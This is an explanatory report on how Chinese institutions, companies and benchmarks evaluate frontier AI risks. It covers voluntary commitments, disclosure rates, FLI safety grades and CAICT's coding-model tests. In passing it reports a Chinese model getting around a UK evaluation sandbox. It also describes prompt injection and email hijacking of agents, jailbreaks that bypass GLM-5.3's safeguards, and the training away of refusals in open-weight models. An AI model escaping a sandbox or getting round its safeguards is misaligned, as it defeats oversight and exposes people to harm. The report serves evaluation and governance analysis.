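# Chinese initiatives for common frontier AI risk evaluation

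## What do frontier AI risk evaluations measure, and who runs them in China?

Frontier AI risk evaluation tests the most capable general-purpose AI models ("frontier AI") for their potential to cause severe, large-scale harm. Evaluators try to find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it might act outside human direction in a way that people could not easily reverse. Developers test their own models, and government institutes, research laboratories and non-profit groups also run tests. In China, industry alliances, standards bodies and laboratories have published benchmarks, risk frameworks and company commitments since 2024.

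These evaluators have no common procedure. Two of them can test the same model for the same danger and reach different conclusions because they set different tasks, give the model different tools or use different thresholds for risk. Models also spread easily between countries. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) at the UK AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Whether a Chinese evaluator would have seen the same behaviour depends on the test it ran and how hard it tried to elicit the behaviour.

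### Capability, safeguards and propensity

A capability test shows what a model can do. In a harmless example, an evaluator puts a bug in a short program, asks the model to fix it, and checks whether the corrected program runs. Frontier risk evaluations use tasks closer to a real danger, but success likewise shows that the model has the ability being tested.

A safeguard test measures whether a model refuses or blocks harmful requests, including when someone tries to trick it. An evaluator can practice this by telling a model to keep a made-up password secret, then trying to get the model to reveal it in a few hundred conversations. The score is the share of conversations in which the model doesn't reveal the password.

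Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when no one is prompting it toward a particular behavior. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to summarize an attached report but leave out the attachment, then count how often the model points out that the file is missing and how often it invents a summary.

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, and how its developer releases it affects which result matters most. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify their parameters. Users can therefore train such a model to stop refusing requests. This makes a high safeguard score limited evidence of safety, and the capability score better indicates what a determined person could use the model to do.

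### Why a score is not yet a threshold

Most published results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Evaluators run each benchmark on many models, and the scores are good for ranking the models. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator should act, for example by delaying a release.

If a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about laboratory practice, someone still has to establish what that score means outside the test by finding out how experts do on the same questions and whether people with the model get further on a real task than people with only a search engine. Then someone has to choose a cut-off and decide what action follows when a model reaches it. The score also has sampling error. If the 100 questions are a random sample of all the questions the evaluator might have asked, the standard error is √(0.7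 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 61 to 79. This test alone therefore could not settle whether the model is above or below a cut-off of 75.

At the Seoul AI Summit in May 2024, developers pledged to write safety frameworks with concrete risk thresholds that would trigger protective action. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that one Chinese company, Zhipu.AI, signed at the time, and that 01.AI and MiniMax followed in 2025. This kind of pledge leaves each company to set its own thresholds and choose the tests for them.

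### Elicitation

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and attempts an evaluator uses to draw out a model's full ability. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a certain kind of puzzle on each try, an evaluator who allows one try per puzzle records about 20%. An evaluator who allows ten independent tries and counts any success records about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) for the same model. The ten-try score is more relevant if the concern is a patient attacker who can check the answers, while the one-try score is more relevant if mistakes are serious and there is no second chance.

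Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and weak attacks make its safeguards look stronger than they are, so a poor evaluation tends to make the model seem safer. A thorough evaluation takes access and money. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) point out that serious evaluators need far more than a public interface to the model. They need saved versions from training, data on the model's internal activity and a way to tell whether the test questions have leaked into the training data. Several Chinese participants argued that US chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to dispute that thorough testing is expensive.

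### Anquan: safety, security or both

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Ding translates it as "Safety/Security" in *ChinAI #351*, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Graylin and colleagues explain that in Chinese usage the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control or to cyber and weapons risks. Their contacts close to the regulators described the working definition as security and control of information.

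Critics regard this as a substantive difference. The China Media Project argued in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that key parts of the official view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites a study that found political requirements are a growing part of China's technical standards for generative AI.

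A Chinese "safety benchmark" may test anything from political content to chemical weapons. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build one. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The plan covers 31 specific risks and includes tests against "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model past its safety barriers. These are safeguard tests in form, but none of the six headings names weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Testing whether a model resists jailbreaks aimed at offensive content would not show whether it can help with a pathogen. Other Chinese evaluators do look at such dangers. Singer and colleagues found work that ranged from outputs harmful to China's national image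 to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though they say its quality and nature are sometimes unclear.

Usage of the term "safety" may be shifting. At the July 2026 conference, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported. Graylin and colleagues report that one leading AI safety researcher joked on the sidelines that they could have written Xi's comments on safety themselves. Readers still need to check a benchmark's task list to learn what it tests, because the title alone is not enough.

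### The bodies and their masters

Several organisations with overlapping members evaluate frontier AI risks in China, which has no single equivalent of the UK AI Security Institute. The government departments behind these organisations hold most of the power to compel companies.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct authority over AI services. Its *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), a draft revision of the rules on internet information services, sets out how it divides responsibility with other departments. The CAC supervises online content and enforces the rules on it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the telecommunications authority, controls market access and network resources, and the police handle cybercrime. Each can compel companies within its own area, but none of these areas is frontier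 risk as such.

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes China's AI security standards, including a voluntary risk framework first issued in 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in a later roadmap about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. TC260 cannot punish companies, and its standards bind them only when a law or a regulator makes them binding. The standards do not require outside testing, but The Straits Times notes that they allow developers to commission third-party assessments.

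MIIT works in this field mainly through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body. CAICT recruits companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry consortium guided by MIIT. Seventeen companies had signed safety commitments through the alliance by mid-2025. Companies take part in CAICT's testing by invitation, and Ding reports that CAICT asked companies to register for its 2026 assessments. Neither CAICT nor the alliance has the regulatory power to compel developers to take part, though a company may find it awkward to refuse a body so close to MIIT.

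Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most technically capable evaluator in China. It trains its own large models, the InternLM family, and runs OpenCompass, a platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. This work gives its staff the engineering knowledge needed for elicitation, but training models also makes the laboratory a competitor of the companies whose models it might evaluate. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or anyone else, or that its findings automatically influence regulatory approval.

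The people who design the voluntary tests are also helping to write the national standards. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and a CAICT official, Wei Kai, is one of the vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for work on frontier risks in advance and for exploring how countries might recognise each other's evaluation results.

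Concordia AI, the Beijing-based organisation that publishes that newsletter, also convenes safety discussions and runs its own evaluations. *AI Safety in China* describes Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform as an effort at independent evaluation. The platform's second version appeared in July 2026. Concordia AI has no official authority over developers. Much of what English-language readers know about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, which takes part in the field it reports on.

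The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) studies which risks evaluators should look for. Its director is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose group developed ForesightSafety Bench, a benchmark that includes catastrophic and existential risks. Singer and colleagues describe the institute as something like an AI safety institute for the Beijing municipality, but no known rule requires developers to submit models to it.

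### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as the Chinese equivalent of other countries' national AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, trace it to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes. Chinese experts already in touch with foreign colleagues wanted a counterpart. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system without specifying which risks it meant. Over the following months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become China's institute.

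The resulting association, launched in Paris in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit, is a network, with no single institution chosen over the others. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which remain independent. Its best-known figures are the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Fu has said that the association has government support, but it was unclear which department gave it and on what terms. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year.

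CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. It did not test models itself and showed few signs of taking on domestic oversight, let alone of being able to compel a developer. Its founders called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could be catastrophic, but gave no figures.

After the 2026 conference, Graylin and colleagues suggested that foreigners looking for China's one safety institute may have been asking the wrong question, because a distributed network was doing more and more of the work. This view has some merit, since Shanghai builds testing tools, Beijing defines risks, and CAICT brings in the companies. But distributing the work does not give any organization the right to see a model before release, and Graylin and colleagues also say that China still lacks independent national evaluation.

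### The compulsory track

China also has mandatory rules for generative AI services. The CAC and several other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August, as China Daily notes. A provider whose public service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must file it with the authorities. Applications that only call an already filed model go through a lighter registration with the local cyberspace office.

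China's register of generative AI services listed 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals had grown to 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November 2026. Providers must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

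Chinese authorities enforce their AI rules. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC can take down public services that have not filed, and companion chatbots that pass certain size thresholds, such as one million registered users, must undergo a security assessment. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the authorities acted against more than 14,000 non-compliant products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI applications.

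The regime mainly tests content. The 2023 rules require providers to carry out safety or security evaluations, which Singer and colleagues describe as focused primarily on preventing politically sensitive output. Unlike a frontier risk scheme, the rules cover a service because of its influence on public opinion or its number of users, and a model's dangerous capabilities play no comparable part. A filing number is therefore weak evidence about a model's risks involving weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

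Compulsory rules have begun to move towards those subjects. Joint guidelines issued in May 2026 on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) list "operational loss of control" among the risks and require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The draft revision of the internet rules adds a section on AI that includes responses to larger safety risks, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). Yicai's summary of the draft mentions no capability tests or thresholds. For now, testing for the most serious dangers depends largely on what companies agree to do.

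## What have Chinese AI companies promised to test, and what have they published?

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a common set of voluntary safety promises in December 2024. The AIIA organised the pledge and CAICT announced it. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. They also included companies that few people would call frontier developers, such as the face-recognition firm Megvii and the telephone operator China Mobile. Moonshot was not among the first signatories.

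The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six clauses. Their wording matters because the alliance's earlier promises have influenced law. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that alliance working groups led by CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

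### The six clauses

Under Clause I, which covers organisation, each company promises to designate a leader for AI safety and security, set up a specialist team to assess risks, and manage risk from development to deployment. Companies also promise to take "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases and to define "realistic safety risk baselines". These baselines are the closest thing in the text to a threshold, but they fall well short of one because a company could set a baseline, keep it private and never decide what to do when a model crosses it.

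Under Clause II, on model testing, companies promise to have experts deliberately attack their models (red-teaming) before each release or update. For large models, they are to prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. This list is sensible for testing a product, but a company could complete it without finding out whether its model can help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a network.

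Clauses III and IV mostly cover ordinary information security. Companies promise to protect their training data from poisoning (when someone plants corrupt examples), to encrypt operational data and limit access to it, and to stop their models from giving out private information. They also promise regular penetration tests of the hardware and software that run their AI systems, and an incident response plan. These measures protect a company and its users from intruders, but they do less to stop someone from using the model itself to cause harm, especially if the company lets anyone download it.

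In clause V, on transparency, companies commit to disclosing their safety measures and describing a model's capabilities, areas of application and limitations. They also commit to telling the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. They do not promise to publish test results, so a paragraph in the terms of service might be enough to meet the commitment.

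Clause VI, on research, comes closest to addressing loss of control. Companies promise to assess risks in new areas such as AI agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and to share what they find. But this commits them only to research, so a company could keep the promise without testing its models for loss of control before releasing them.

The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text has no deadline, auditor or penalty. Singer still thinks the promises matter, because the industry ministry backs CAICT and Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely. These ties to government are a stronger reason to expect companies to take part than to expect them to test for dangers that the clauses leave out.

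### What the Seoul text adds

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul pledge, formally the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began with sixteen companies. They are Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which both joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). All three also signed the Chinese text. Singer writes that the creators of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the small number of Chinese signatories does not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

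Both texts include red-teaming, openness about what models can and can't do, internal safety structures, and research. Some of the language is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure, and its line on open-source releases covers the way many Chinese companies distribute their best models.

The Seoul text goes further on thresholds. Its signatories promise to publish a safety framework, to define when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable", and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below that level. The Chinese text has "baselines" in clause I instead of a threshold, and it includes no promise to stop development or deployment.

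Suppose a company finds that its new model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, and that attackers can defeat all of the model's safeguards. A Seoul signatory has promised not to deploy the model if this crosses the company's own threshold. A company that signed only the Chinese text has promised to have a safety team, test the model and tell the public about potential risks, but it could do all of that and still release the model without breaking any explicit clause.

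Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after a crackdown on technology companies had hurt the economy. The mix of signatories may also be part of the explanation, since a text that seventeen very different companies can sign will tend to cover what they have in common, and thresholds for catastrophic risk have little relevance to a telephone operator.

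The stronger Seoul wording has led to little action by its Chinese signatories. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) says that none of them had fulfilled the pledge and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, finds that the Western companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line.

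### The dispute over DeepSeek, and the promises on agents

According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese companies' commitments reappeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 under CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. AI Frontiers calls it a second round of commitments and describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent", which makes it sound as though DeepSeek had declined to sign.

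A reader replied to the article that this is highly misleading. According to the reader, the supposed second round was the AIIA's plan for upcoming work, and no company had signed it yet, so DeepSeek could not have refused. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed, in July 2025, how they had carried out the original promises in the seven months since signing.

If the reader is right about what the document was, DeepSeek's absence means nothing. To support its charge, AI Frontiers would need a list of companies that signed the new version, without DeepSeek on it, and the article doesn't give one. DeepSeek's 2024 signature stands either way. The July disclosures count in the companies' favour, since the original text set no date for them. But they are the companies' own descriptions of their testing processes, and outsiders can't learn from them how a particular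 model performed.

The AIIA then led a separate set of commitments on agent safety, which thirteen companies signed in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI. On 5 February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions of OpenClaw, an agent program that was spreading quickly in China. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The AIIA responded by focusing on the cloud companies that host such agents, collecting good practice from them and running security tests.

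Companies have not always published test results for the risks they promised to assess. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model, it noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own on agent security benchmarks. CAISI ran its own safeguard test, which measured how often an attacker could hijack the model through an email, a calendar event or a document and get it to carry out a malicious task. Zhipu had signed the 2024 promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and to share its research, but that promise doesn't oblige it to publish a score for each model.

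### 857 releases

The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to count how much Chinese developers publish. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report on the study, gives these figures:

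| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that matches the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure of any kind | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases with some kind of safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies' record look somewhat worse than it is. The count starts in 2021, well before the commitments, and weights minor releases the same as flagships. Developers often release one model in several sizes and versions, and nobody would expect a full set of weapons tests on the smallest. A count of flagship models released since December 2024 would be a fairer measure of whether the companies kept their promises. The companies may also have run tests they didn't publish, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges.

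Of the 31 releases with a matching result, 22 had one only after launch. A late result still helps people decide whether to use a model. But a company can't take back a model's parameters once people have downloaded them, so if the result for an open-weight model comes after release, it is too late for anyone outside the company to object to releasing it.

All of the nine companies except Moonshot and StepFun signed the AIIA commitments in 2024, if ByteDance counts as a signatory through Volcano Engine. The seven signatories promised to test their models and describe the risks, but not to publish scores, so all of them may have kept their promises even if outsiders can see almost nothing of their testing. CAICT has published some results, but Concordia AI notes that it has usually anonymized them, so readers cannot tell which company's model did badly.

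### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index allows a comparison between three Chinese companies and American ones, which SemiAnalysis's figures don't because they cover only Chinese companies. A panel of seven experts, including Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI, graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The table includes Anthropic, which came first, for comparison.

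| Area | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

Risk assessment is the row most relevant to the promises. It covers tests of dangerous capabilities, how openly a company describes its elicitation, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and testing by outsiders before release. All three Chinese companies got an F. The institute writes that the lowest-scoring companies in this area offered "little to no substance to assess". None of the nine companies, including the leaders, had run a trial with human participants on its flagship model.

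None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, two years after Zhipu promised one in Seoul. Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud avoided an F in that area partly because they have dedicated safety teams, which clause I of the Chinese text calls for. The panel also gave some credit for signing commitments, although one reviewer called these "generic and used only as a reference".

The index has weaknesses, some of which particularly disadvantage Chinese companies. The panel worked mainly from public information, and the institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It tried to compensate with a survey, but Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing depend on whether a company has joined or endorsed something outside China, such as the EU's code of practice, the G7's reporting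 scheme or the institute's own survey. A Chinese company could be careful about safety and still score badly on those indicators.

This doesn't explain the Fs for risk assessment, because any company can publish a capability test without joining anything. A general bias against China can't explain the ranking either, since Elon Musk's xAI also failed and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33, below DeepSeek. The institute also gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge the companies purely by Western habits.

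The reviewers criticized the Chinese companies most sharply for deferring to government guidance on the most extreme risks, an approach the index calls "complete passivity". China's rules focus on content, so a company that does only what they require has little reason to test for weapons or loss-of-control risks. The company might fairly answer that the law expects it to follow the regulator.

### Tests and releases since August 2026

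Several Chinese developers have published more since the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) collects these cases and argues that the companies are getting more serious about safety. Most of these cases also came after SemiAnalysis stopped counting in September.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, is the most instructive case because outsiders have tested the result. The company launched it with high scores on two tests of cyber capability. ChinaTechNews's *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports 84.5% on CyberGym, just above the 83.8% that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored at its debut, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double the previous model's score. Working with two universities and several Chinese security firms, Zhipu also used the model to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities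 in 269 software projects. Zhipu presented all this as good news for defenders. These results also measure a capability that matters for frontier risk, and they show that a company may readily publish such results when they double as advertising.

Zhipu did hold back the model's parameters on safety grounds. It carried out security reviews and then released the parameters in stages. According to ChinaTechNews's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. These precautions are an example of the "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases that Zhipu had promised in 2024. The company also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model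 to reject malicious tasks.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. This finding calls for some caution because they work for Anthropic, a direct competitor, and also reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. But it is not surprising for an open-weight model. Screening and monitoring work while Zhipu runs the model on its own servers, but someone who downloads it can leave both out. The only remaining safeguard is then the model's training to refuse, which further training can undo. Staging the release delayed this problem but could not prevent it.

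Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. For an open-weight model, this has an advantage over training it to refuse harmful requests, because anyone who trains the refusals away will have a less capable model. But showing that the model is safe to release also requires a threshold to compare its remaining capabilities with.

Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in the training data for its Hy4 model, which it announced on 4 November. Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, writes that the aim was to reduce misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research. At the announcement, Tencent (2026) said that the model's parameters and a system card, which describes a model's abilities, risks and tests, would both follow within days. The card would therefore come after the launch, but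 for an open-weight model the date the parameters are released matters more. Tencent later published the card, which is 81 pages long. Thorbecke writes that it includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.

DeepSeek also commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, which goes beyond the testing clause it signed in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek abandoned safety commitments in 2025. However, the developer chooses the evaluator and decides how much access to give in a commissioned assessment, and nobody can require DeepSeek to commission another for its next model.

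## What does the AI Safety Benchmark of China's industry alliance test?

CAICT and the AIIA launched the AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. It is more a testing programme than a strict benchmark, because CAICT picks a new subject every few months instead of running a fixed set of tasks. Scores from early 2025 and late 2026 therefore measure different things. The table sorts the main rounds by type of test.

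| Round | Subject | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Content, attacks, attitudes to power and humanity | Safeguard and propensity |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | Attacks such as prompt injection | Safeguard |
| First quarter 2025 | Hallucination (inventing facts) | Propensity |
| July 2025 | Coding models | Safeguard and capability combined |
| First quarter 2026 | Agents on phones and other devices | Mostly safeguard |
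| Third quarter 2026 | Sycophancy (giving in to the user) | Propensity |

None of these is a pure capability test, the kind that matters most for open-weight models. The benchmark's official list has included frontier risks since February 2026, but the most detailed results on any of them still come from the 2025 test of coding models, which is relevant to cyberattacks.

### The early rounds, and who kept testing

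Concordia AI lists the 2024 version's three dimensions as content safety, adversarial safety and application safety. Some of the questions went further than those headings suggest. In *Abandoned?*, a summer 2025 issue of the ChinAI newsletter, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding mentions the topics "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". CAICT was therefore asking about something close to loss of control in its first round, although a model's answers to questions about power are weak evidence of what it would do with a task and a set of tools.

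By the end of 2024, the benchmark tested how well models resist attacks such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the material a model reads. CAICT ran these tests on seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The next round, published on 8 May 2025, tested only for hallucination.

Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated after their launch. CAICT's was updated far more regularly than the other two, with new results every quarter. SuperCLUE-Safety, which the benchmarking group SuperCLUE published in September 2023, had last changed in January 2024, although the group was updating its other benchmarks at least weekly. Flames, a Chinese-language test of value alignment from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, came out in November 2023. Its developers last updated its code page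 on 11 December 2023, and its leaderboard still showed the original results. Scores that old are little use for judging later models, and model developers have had plenty of time to train on the questions, deliberately or not.

Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh, and some evidence supports this. A September 2024 article reported SuperCLUE-Safety results for a model from the phone maker Oppo, so someone was still using the benchmark. In December 2024, SuperCLUE and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also released a separate security benchmark that includes jailbreak prompts.

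Ding's one criticism of CAICT was that its scope seemed to be shrinking towards hallucination. He withdrew it in March 2026, writing in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that he had been wrong and had missed its detailed tests of coding models. Concordia AI nevertheless describes 2025 as a year of narrowing, with published results on hallucination and coding security only. That seems the fairer description, because two subjects are still fewer than the 2024 launch covered.

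### Fifteen coding models

The coding test covered 15 open-source models, nine of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT released the ratings in July 2025 and the full results on 24 November, alongside a 58-page report on AI safety. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarises both.

CAICT grouped the coding tasks by input and output. In text-to-code tasks, the user describes a program and the model writes it. In code-to-code tasks, the model rewrites an existing program, for example in another programming language. In code-to-text tasks, the model explains what a program does. Across these tasks, CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with malicious software.

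| Finding | Rate |
|---|---|
| Non-experts obtained working attack code | 32.7% of attempts |
| Output could cause real harm without any changes | 9.5% of outputs |
| Models refused under advanced prompt attacks | Below 40% |
| Models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious ends | 53.7% |

The 9.5% may be a share of everything the models wrote, which would mean that roughly one request in ten produced something ready to use. If it is a share of only the working attack code, about 3% of requests did (0.327 × 0.095). Code-to-text tasks also produced errors, but CAICT judged that they had less potential for misuse.

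CAICT then gave each model one of four risk ratings. It rated one model "controllable risk", three low, nine medium and two high. It rated coding models as a group medium risk.

These ratings measure the risk from a model as its developer released it, with its refusals in place. A model produces working attack code only if it doesn't refuse the request and is able to write the code. A model that never refuses but whose code works only 30% of the time therefore scores 30%, the same as a model that refuses 70% of requests and otherwise always writes working code. If a user downloads both and trains the refusals away, the first still scores 30% and the second rises to 100%, assuming the training doesn't damage its abilities. All 15 models were open-source, so users could do this, but a single combined rate doesn't show which models would become more dangerous. The rating also counts ordinary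 malfunctions, which makes it even harder to read as a measure of cyber risk.

Neither newsletter mentions the scores that separate medium from high, or any consequence for the two high-risk models, although the labels look like thresholds. "High" is the worst rating in the coding test but the second worst in an industry standard that CAICT drafted with 22 other organisations. According to 宋 (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, the standard has been in force since 1 November 2026 and grades risks as serious, high, medium or low by the damage they would do.

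The headline figure of 32.7% also has no baseline, such as the success rate of non-experts using only a search engine. The 2025 figures probably understate what current Chinese models can do, because Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which has much stronger cyber abilities, a year after these ratings.

### What the missing names hide

ChinAI notes that most of the results in CAICT's November report are anonymous. The totals still show that at least five of Alibaba's nine coding models were rated medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models tested had those ratings and DeepSeek and Zhipu together had only six models in the test. The totals don't establish a similar minimum for DeepSeek or Zhipu. DeepSeek's two models, for example, could be the two rated high risk, or they could both be among the four safest.

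A bank choosing a coding model can't use anonymous results to avoid a bad one. Another laboratory can't repeat the test on the same model to check the result, and outsiders can't tell whether a company's next version improved. The 3.6% disclosure rate that China Economic Review reported counts only results tied to a specific model, so anonymous scores don't raise it.

Anonymity may well be needed to test unreleased models or closed products, because CAICT cannot compel companies to take part and few would volunteer for public embarrassment. This is a weaker reason for anonymity in the coding test, because anyone can download an open-source model and test it without asking. CAICT may simply not want to shame members of an alliance it helps to run.

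CAICT has named a model at least once, when it and the financial technology company Ant Group tested the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. They found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". CAICT therefore inspects the working as well as the answer, which evaluators looking for deception also need to do. But Chinese content rules treat many topics as sensitive that have no connection with catastrophic harm. Separately, Peking University researchers found that an innocent-looking prompt could set off endless reasoning in R1, which wastes computing power and could put a service out of action.

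CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful output 200% more often under attack. That means the rate tripled, which could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Without the starting rate or the model's name, the figure is nearly useless to outsiders.

### How CAICT ranked frontier risks in 2025

The November report has a category for frontier risks, which includes "alignment resistance" and AI systems developing self-awareness. As an example of self-awareness, CAICT cites a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. This is a rather weak example, since two programs can exchange data in an efficient code without being aware of anything.

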